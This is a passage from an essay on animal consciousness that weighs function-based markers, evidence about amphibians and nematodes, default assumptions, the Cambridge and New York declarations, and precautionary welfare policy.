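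Birch and Andrews are right that identifying a defeater takes some theory, but how much is less clear. Crump and colleagues report wide agreement that sentience in humans and other mammals depends on brain regions that combine information from many sources, though researchers disagree about which ones. If that is right, an animal with no way to combine such information is less likely to be conscious, whichever theory turns out to be correct. But the evidence comes from mammals, so it cannot rule out that some animals produce experience in an entirely different way. It also does not count against consciousness in crabs or bees, because their brains combine information from several senses.

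### Markers tied to a function

If consciousness gives animals a particular ability, researchers can test whether an animal has that ability. This is the most promising basis for the symmetry view, because an experiment can show that an ability is missing as well as that it is present. Researchers can do this even when an animal's brain differs from ours, just as a biologist can find out whether a crab sees without first comparing its eyes with ours.

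Several researchers have proposed suitable functions for consciousness. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms gives the example of holding one's breath. Breathing is normally automatic, but the growing urge to inhale lets a person choose what to do about it. Veit thinks consciousness helps animals weigh competing actions. He accepts that the current lack of evidence about insects is not evidence that they lack consciousness, but expects thorough studies to settle the matter. Branding summarises the proposed functions as combining information across the senses and over time to decide what to do in new situations.

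Hermit crabs choose heavier shells in stronger currents. In one experiment, crabs in a maze gave up a better shell for a worse one that would fit through a narrow exit. By one proposed standard, an animal that never adjusted its choices to its circumstances, as these crabs do, would probably not be conscious.

Branding does not think that penguins, which have wings but cannot fly, refute the inference from a missing function to a missing trait. Most animals that cannot fly have no wings, so someone who knew only that penguins are flightless could reasonably guess that they have none. The guess would be wrong, but symmetry supporters don't claim certainty. They could also hesitate to make the inference if an animal's recent ancestors had the function.

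A more serious worry is that consciousness may do different things in different animals. Similarly, reptiles use keratin for scales and claws, while mammals also use it for hooves and fur. Biologists know this because they can detect keratin wherever it occurs. To find out what consciousness does across the animal kingdom, they would first have to know which animals have it, which leads back to the Catch-22. In *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Veit replies to a critic of his approach who doubts that consciousness is an adaptation. If that critic is right, consciousness may have no function whose absence researchers could look for.

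The proposals also rely on what people can do unconsciously. Crump and colleagues report finding no evidence that people can weigh a risk of injury against a reward, or flexibly tend a wound, without conscious experience. If unconscious humans cannot do these things, an animal that does them is probably not operating like an unconscious human. But this argument itself relies on missing evidence, and Brown and Birch write that critics object that researchers do not fully know how trade-offs are linked to consciousness.

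Branding suggests a way around the worry about varying functions. The abilities on these lists seem to require access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning and control of action. If phenomenal and access consciousness always occur together, an animal that lacked access would also lack experience, whatever function experience serves. This would save the symmetry view, but defending that claim requires a theory of consciousness, and the main attraction of starting from functions was that researchers would not need one.

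Consciousness can also help an animal learn without guaranteeing that it will. Birch's facilitation hypothesis is that consciously perceiving a stimulus makes certain kinds of learning easier. An animal might feel simple pains and still fail at trace conditioning because its memory is too short. So even if the hypothesis holds for every species, failing a learning task is good evidence against consciousness only when the animal has everything else the task requires.

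### Amphibians

Cabanac claimed on experimental grounds that amphibians lack conscious emotions, a rare case of a researcher ruling out a large group of vertebrates. He theorized that a conscious animal has a private model of the world, which lets it imagine actions and compare them by how pleasant or unpleasant the results would be.

Besides the lack of observed play, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two experimental grounds for excluding amphibians. They had shown no sign of learning to avoid a taste linked to illness, and no sign of emotional fever, which is a rise in body temperature during stress such as gentle handling.

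The claim about play did not come from a test, and the behaviour of poison dart frogs has undermined it. The negative results on taste and fever are better evidence because they came from experiments, but a conscious frog could easily fail both tests. If LeDoux is right that separate circuits produce feelings and bodily reactions to threat, a frog might feel afraid without its temperature rising. An animal that cannot connect a taste with illness may still learn to avoid other harms, as amphibians do with damaging stimuli.

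Water maze experiments suggest that the frogs use something like a mental map of their surroundings, which is plausibly part of the private model in Cabanac's own theory. Some amphibians also prefer naturalistic surroundings and the company of particular individuals.

All this weakens the case for exclusion but doesn't show that frogs have feelings. Dart frogs are also unusual among the amphibians studied, so their abilities are weak evidence about salamanders. The encyclopedia's authors think the strongest case for amphibians comes from basic brain structures that all vertebrates share. Evidence about fish also matters, because amphibians are more closely related to mammals than most fish are. If fish and mammals both inherited consciousness from a common ancestor, amphibians would lack it only if they had lost it.

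### Nematodes

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, seems to be one of the easiest animals to rule out as conscious. Feinberg and Mallatt concluded that roundworms are not conscious, partly because they seemed unable to make trade-offs and did not work to obtain painkillers or rewards.

*What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?* (Quaid, 2025) summarises and quotes a paper in which Andrews applies the eight criteria for pain to this worm. According to the quoted passage, the worms have nociceptors, and morphine delays their reaction to heat by an amount that depends on the dose. They learn associations involving taste, smell, temperature and oxygen, and have both short-term and long-term memory. A map of the nerve ring that serves as their brain shows circuits that combine sensory information. Andrews is therefore confident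 that the worms meet four of the criteria. Meeting three would be enough for the grade of "substantial" evidence, which hermit crabs and lobsters received in 2022.

In *Independence, weight and priority of evidence for sentience* (2022), the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine concludes instead that the worm probably isn't sentient, because it meets three criteria but fails many others, including the integration of information from different senses. Andrews thinks the worm does integrate this information, so part of their disagreement is about its nervous system, and further research could settle that part.

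They also disagree about what meeting a criterion shows. Irvine argues that every animal with a system for detecting harm seems to have another that dampens it, and that many painkillers act on this dampening system. An animal with nociceptors will therefore usually respond to painkillers, so meeting both criteria is little more evidence than meeting one. She gives more weight to trade-offs, because an animal that makes convincing trade-offs must have nerve pathways connecting harm detection to the rest of its decision-making.

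Irvine also distrusts the criterion for learning because nematodes meet it, but this assumes that nematodes are not sentient, which is the question at issue. A better reason is that people can learn simple associations unconsciously, and their nociceptors can work without any felt pain. Meeting the criteria for learning and nociceptors is therefore weak evidence of sentience in nematodes, and equally weak in a crab that meets them only in the same simple ways.

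Evidence that hungry worms will cross a harmful area to reach food is harder to interpret. It seems to contradict Feinberg and Mallatt, but Birch and his co-reviewers doubted that the behaviour was a true trade-off, since one reflex might simply inhibit another. In *What if worms were sentient?*, Zalucki and colleagues (2023) supposed that worms were sentient and looked for the neurons necessary and sufficient for a trade-off between food and an unpleasant smell. They found that a simple hierarchical network was enough, and concluded that trade-offs are not a criterion for subjective experience in worms.

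They also question whether experience has any role in explaining a behaviour once scientists have described the neurons behind it. But scientists may one day describe the neurons behind human choices just as completely, and this would not show that people choose without feeling anything. Brown and Birch draw a narrower, more convincing conclusion. They agree that the mechanism is plausibly too simple for consciousness, but infer that researchers should look at what kind of trade-off an animal makes and how its brain produces it, rather than dismiss trade-offs altogether.

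The case against consciousness in nematodes now rests mainly on their simplicity. A crab is more likely to be conscious than a worm, because crabs do better on the criteria that matter most. But nobody has a principled figure for how many neurons are too few, and any such figure would have to come from a theory of consciousness. Claims about what worms cannot do have also proved unreliable. Andrews notes that about thirty years ago, scientists assumed worms were too simple to learn.

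Andrews (2022), in *Does the sentience framework imply all animals are sentient?*, asks whether a longer list of markers would make us more confident that every animal is conscious. She considers nematodes and even sponges, which have no neurons. If researchers keep adding markers and count only the ones they find, their confidence will eventually rise for every animal. Researchers who foresee this should either become more confident about all animals now, in line with Andrews's proposal to assume that all animals are conscious, or also count the markers they fail to find. If they count those, sponges are among the strongest candidates for exclusion, since they have nothing resembling the structures that combine information in mammalian brains. That judgement still relies on mammals as the guide to what consciousness requires.

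## What to assume while the evidence is incomplete

Researchers have never tested most animal species for consciousness. People still have to treat these animals as conscious or not, and many rely on a default assumption, which they keep until strong enough evidence overturns it. Suppose two researchers consider a beetle that nobody has studied. Unless shown otherwise, one assumes that animals are not conscious and the other assumes that they are. They classify the beetle differently although they know the same facts, and a small experiment with an unclear result would not change either classification. The default also determines who has to supply the evidence. Baars placed that burden on anyone who denies consciousness to other mammals.

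Biologists disagreed more than a century ago about what to assume when an animal gives no proof of a mind. Washburn's *The Animal Mind* (1908) contrasts Romanes with the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Both accepted learning from experience as proof of a mind. Romanes held that an animal that showed no learning might still be conscious, while Loeb wrote as if the lack of proof showed that it was not. Washburn thought Loeb was relying on the principle that scientists should make no unnecessary assumptions.

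### Why researchers start from "not conscious"

The usual reason for not assuming that animals are conscious is fear of false positives, meaning crediting animals with experiences they lack. A false negative would be denying experiences they have. The moderate in Birch's dialogue says that scientists have traditionally worked much harder to avoid affirming falsehoods than to avoid missing truths. People also see minds where there are none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving shapes, and almost all the viewers described the shapes in human terms, such as fighting or chasing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*.

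Washburn defended Morgan's canon as a correction for the tendency to interpret animals in human terms. She compared it to tipping a boat one way because someone is pulling it the other way. Her example was a dog that cowers and whines when caught stealing. The dog might feel remorse, it might imagine the coming punishment, or earlier punishments might have left it frightened without its knowing why. The canon favours the last explanation. But a dog that feels fear is still conscious, so the canon does not justify assuming that animals feel nothing. That assumption requires the further claim that an unconscious explanation is always safer.

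Some researchers defend the assumption that animals are not conscious by comparing it to the null hypothesis in statistics, which is the assumption that the factor under study makes no difference. Crows drop nuts on roads, and an experimenter might ask whether they are using cars as nutcrackers. She would start by assuming that approaching cars have no effect on nut-dropping, and that any difference comes from chance or from things like the time of day. Statisticians give this assumption a special status because they can calculate how much variation to expect if it is true, but nobody can do this for the hypothesis that crows are not conscious. Andrews and Huss argued in 2014 that sceptics therefore have to explain why their hypothesis should be the null.

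A default can also help create the evidence that seems to support it. Mikhalevich made this point about associative learning, in which an animal links events that occur together. Researchers often prefer it to explanations involving more complex thought, partly because it seems to occur in so many species. But if they choose it whenever both explanations fit, it will seem common partly because they keep choosing it. Similarly, a researcher who assumes that beetles are not conscious has little reason to test them. According to *Ascribing Sentience*, policymakers often lack evidence about a species only because nobody has done the studies, or because the studies were too weak to detect anything.

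People may be biased against recognizing animal minds as well as toward seeing minds everywhere. The believer in Birch's dialogue cites de Waal's idea of "anthropodenial", a tendency to reject any continuity between human and animal minds. People may also overrate human thinking and then fault animals for falling short of it. If all three tendencies are at work, they pull judgments in opposite directions, and nobody knows which pull is stronger.

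### Starting from "all animals are conscious"

Washburn accepted the canon and looked for a test that would exclude some animals, but she did not find one. Learning seemed the best candidate, but the psychologist Robert Yerkes had pointed out that nobody had yet found an organism that could not learn, and that species differed mainly in how fast they learned. A crayfish might need a hundred or more trials to learn something that a frog would learn in twenty, a dog in five and a person in one.

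Washburn thought only very fast learning clearly involved a conscious memory, as when someone opens a combination lock once and can immediately do it again. Cats and dogs learned similar puzzles too slowly to meet this standard, yet she thought their nervous systems were too much like ours for them to lack consciousness. She concluded that nobody could say where consciousness begins, and that "no one can prove the absence of consciousness" in even the simplest creatures. In the 1917 edition, reprinted in *Excerpts from Washburn's The Evidence of Mind* (2023), she argued that there is no evidence for denying a mind to any animal unless we deny it to all.

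She then asked what an amoeba's experience would be like if it had any. Amoebas react the same way to every kind of strong stimulus except food, so she thought they could have no more than three or four kinds of sensation. They also show no sign of recalling the past. Their experience might therefore be a series of separate flashes instead of a continuous stream.

Andrews bases a research strategy on a similar assumption in her 2024 article "All animals are conscious". She starts from the finding that nematodes meet several of the standard criteria for pain. In *New paper in Mind & Language*, she gives researchers three options: accept that the worms are conscious, reject the particular markers they meet, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. She chooses the last. She thinks that only a secure theory of consciousness can answer that question, and that researchers will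 develop one sooner if they assume all animals are conscious and study how their experiences differ. On this approach, a worm's response to morphine would be a clue to what its experience is like, if it has any.

She treats the assumption as provisional. In *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, a post on her website, she accepts that further study might show that some species are not conscious, and hopes that scientists will look for differences between conscious and unconscious behaviour within the species they study.

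Without those comparisons, the strategy could bias the theory it is supposed to produce. If researchers assume that worms are conscious while building the theory, they cannot make consciousness depend on anything worms lack, so the finished theory would count worms as conscious whether or not they feel anything. Comparing two kinds of processing within one animal avoids part of this problem, because researchers might find no such division in worms.

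### Five defaults and their uses

A researcher could start from a group other than "all animals". In *Everything and nothing is conscious*, Sebo (2026) sets out five defaults, each of which would hold until enough evidence counted against it.

| Assume that these are conscious | What the group clearly includes | Where its edge is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| All animals | Vertebrates, molluscs, crustaceans, insects | Sponges are animals but have no neurons, while some plants and fungi behave in surprisingly complex ways |
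| All living beings | Animals, plants, fungi, bacteria | Viruses reproduce only inside a host and have no metabolism |
| All beings with nervous systems | Vertebrates and many invertebrates, including nematodes | Plants and fungi might count if signalling without neurons is enough |
| All beings with complex cognition | Many animals | The group could shrink to humans if it requires language and reason |
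| All beings | Everything that exists | A whole made of conscious parts might not be conscious itself |

The last default comes from panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic property of matter, like mass or charge. A panpsychist need not think that tables have experiences. Perhaps an object made of feeling particles can feel nothing itself, just as an object made of spinning particles need not spin.

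Sebo argues that the best default depends on its purpose. In science, he distinguishes the "actual hypothesis", which best fits the evidence, from the "working hypothesis", which best advances research. A biologist might think that sponges are probably not conscious but assume that they are for a project, because the assumption suggests experiments that nobody would otherwise try. Sebo agrees with Andrews that asking how animals are conscious is often a productive way to work, so he can support her strategy without believing that all animals are conscious.

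Sebo makes a parallel distinction in ethics. The ideal assumption strikes the best balance between the harm of treating objects as subjects and the harm of treating subjects as objects. But people may not be able to follow it, so a simpler or more modest assumption may do more good. For example, people might find it easier to use a rough scale that gives mammals a 90 per cent chance of being conscious, birds 80, other vertebrates 70, octopuses and crabs 60, and other invertebrates 50. Sebo does not offer these figures as his best estimates.

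He acknowledges the problem that audiences do not keep these purposes apart. Someone who hears a scientist assume that all living things are conscious may conclude that the evidence supports this. Merely discussing an idea can make it seem more plausible. A scientist who uses Andrews's default in the laboratory and then advises a government has to change assumptions and say so.

### Doing without a default

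In *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, the philosopher Mike Dacey rejects defaults altogether. Dacey argues that comparing a default model to a null hypothesis confuses two kinds of claim. A statistical hypothesis is about the pattern in the measurements, such as that crows drop as many nuts with cars present as without. A substantive hypothesis is about what goes on in the crow's mind. Many different accounts of the crow's mind fit either pattern, so rejecting the statistical hypothesis does not refute any of them. Experimenters can therefore use statistical nulls without treating any theory of animal minds as the default.

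Mikhalevich would keep defaults but choose each one according to the evidence. Dacey considers this an improvement, but objects that the chosen hypothesis gets the same protection "whether it wins by an inch or a mile". He would instead compare all the candidate explanations at once and give each as much credibility as the whole body of evidence supports.

Using probabilities has a similar effect. Sebo suggests starting from a middling figure, or from a range such as 10 to 90 per cent, for creatures that seem relevantly similar to those we already consider conscious. If an animal has the invented reliable sign, which 90 per cent of conscious animals and 10 per cent of others show, the range moves to between 50 and 99 per cent. If the animal lacks it, the range moves to between 1 and 50 per cent. An animal that also had a second, independent sign of the same kind would be at 90 per cent or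 more, whatever the starting point within the range. The starting assumption therefore matters less as strong evidence accumulates. Weak evidence still changes the figures a little, whereas it changes nothing under an all-or-nothing default.

For a beetle no one has studied, though, the starting estimate is all we have, so it works much like a default assumption. Giving the estimate as a range at least shows how uncertain it is, but doesn't settle whether legislators should protect beetles.

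### Two declarations

Groups of scientists have twice tried to summarise the evidence for the public. *The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness* (2012) was written by Philip Low and signed by the participants at a conference. The signatories concluded that humans are not unique in having "the neurological substrates that generate consciousness", and that all mammals and birds and many other creatures, including octopuses, also have them. They added that animals without a neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, might still have emotional feelings.

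This wording is only slightly more cautious than saying that animals are conscious. If certain brain structures generate consciousness, an animal that has them in working order is conscious. The claim depends on the signatories being right about which structures those are, and researchers still disagree about that. Some journalists left out the detail about brains. *Frankfurt Declaration on the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness* quotes a New Scientist headline, "Animals are conscious and should be treated as such".

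In the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness of April 2024, the signatories find "strong scientific support" for consciousness in other mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects (text reproduced in Why Evolution Is True, *Scientists call for reexamination of animal consciousness*, 2024). They add that when there is such a possibility, it is irresponsible to ignore it in decisions that affect the animal. They included far more animals than the Cambridge signatories, who had put octopuses on the same footing as mammals, but claimed less about most of them.

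Andrews, Birch, Sebo and Toni Sims explain the terms in *Background* (2024), a companion document. "Strong support" means that many lines of evidence point the same way but are not conclusive. A "realistic possibility" means that the chance is high enough to justify more research and serious consideration of the animal's welfare. They give no numerical threshold, and the definition depends on what the chance justifies. Two people could therefore agree that bees have a 10 per cent chance of being conscious but disagree about whether that is a realistic possibility, because they disagree about how much a small risk of suffering matters.

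The document gives ten examples of the evidence. In one, crayfish avoided the bright parts of a maze more after electric shocks, but explored them again after being given a drug that relieves anxiety in people. Bumblebees repeatedly rolled small wooden balls for no reward, and did so more when relaxed. Three hours after encountering a prey animal, cuttlefish could indicate whether they had seen it or smelled it. Cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, scraped at a coloured mark on their bodies after seeing it in a mirror. The wrasse evidence bears mainly on self-consciousness, which is a separate question.

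The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau argues in The Transmitter's *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress* that the New York signatories overstated the evidence even for mammals and birds. He says their evidence shows flexible behaviour, which can occur without phenomenal consciousness. People with blindsight avoid obstacles that they say they cannot see, and decapitated insects and even plants show some signs of learning. Phenomenal consciousness is difficult to measure even in people. Someone who glances at a number plate cannot recall all of it, but can report some of the characters if a cue directs her to them. Researchers still disagree about whether this shows that she experienced every character.

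Lau would like to believe that mammals and birds probably have experiences, but considers the findings suggestive at best. He worries that announcing strong support implies that scientists can already measure consciousness reliably, which could hold back efforts to develop better tests. He also questions the signatories' claim of "wide agreement", because sceptics such as LeDoux doubt the evidence even for rodents. He reports that statements about fish sentience have made research funding harder to obtain.

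Lau objects that none of the evidence points unequivocally to phenomenal consciousness, but the organisers do not claim that it does. They compare markers to symptoms, which make a disease more likely without proving it. His objection to the word "strong" is more convincing. None of the organisers' ten examples is mainly about a mammal, so the list does little to support the declaration's most confident claim. The best case for mammals comes from the brain structures and ancestry they share with us, and Lau's examples of unconscious behaviour do little to weaken it. The same kind of case is weaker for birds.

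The number of signatures on the declaration does not show whether there is wide agreement, because people who disagree do not sign. About 40 people signed at first, and 536 had signed by January 2025. The Hill's *It's 'irresponsible' to ignore widespread consciousness across animal world* reports that scientists at the launch argued, sometimes heatedly, about whether to issue a declaration at all. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami thinks the signatories rely on a confused concept of consciousness, and that no declaration is needed to establish that animals see, hear and have sensations.

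### Precaution in policy

Birch thinks that policymakers should not apply the scientist's usual caution about false positives to animals, because refusing to recognise real suffering could do great harm. He proposes that a welfare scientist advising on a policy should accept that a species has a given mental state if accepting it can be expected to lead to better welfare than not accepting it. On this rule, the right standard of evidence depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

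Any such principle needs a limit. *Edible insects* points out that protecting everything not conclusively shown to lack sentience would mean protecting inanimate objects, in case panpsychism is true. In 2017 Birch suggested protecting a whole order once at least one of its species shows one credible indicator of sentience. An order is the level of classification that groups crabs, lobsters and shrimps together as decapods. Under this rule, evidence from shore crabs would protect penaeid shrimps, which few people have studied. Fleas traditionally have an order to themselves, so evidence from flies would not protect them. The old default still applies to orders without such an indicator.

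Michael Woodruff thinks the minimum is too low and wants many more independent indicators. Rachael Brown thinks it is too strict when several weak lines of evidence agree but none is statistically significant alone.

Sebo describes another approach, which multiplies the chance that an animal is conscious by how much it could suffer if it were. If ants had a 10 per cent chance of being conscious and could suffer a tenth as much as people, the worst apparent ant pain would count about 1 per cent as much as the worst human pain. The method avoids an all-or-nothing threshold, but both figures are guesses. If pains can be added, the worst pain of a hundred ants would count about as much as that of one person, so a small error in either figure could greatly affect policy.

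Dawkins would rather not make welfare depend on consciousness. In 1988 she wrote that concern for animal welfare is concern for animals' feelings, according to Birch's reply to her, *Should Animal Welfare Be Defined in Terms of Consciousness?* (2022). She now says that an animal has good welfare if it is healthy and has what it wants. Researchers can measure both, and people with very different views about animal minds can accept the results. In *What Do Animals Want?*, she says that resting the ethical case on a problem that has baffled people for years is "not good for animals".

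Surgery on newborns supports Dawkins's point, since Anand changed practice with evidence about recovery. But if the babies had recovered equally well without fentanyl, measures of health would have given doctors no reason to use it, and a paralysed baby cannot show what it wants. Birch accepts that definitions like Dawkins's make it easier to check whether a measure of welfare works, but he prefers a definition that includes consciousness because it better explains why welfare matters.

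Dawkins's definition also does not identify which organisms' wants count. A nematode approaches food and avoids harm, and a plant grows towards light. Dawkins writes that decisions about what to eat and how to control pests depend on which animals we think are conscious. Her definition works best for animals that people have already decided to care about, such as the farmed chickens she has studied. For beetles and worms, policymakers still need a rule about how much evidence of consciousness is enough.
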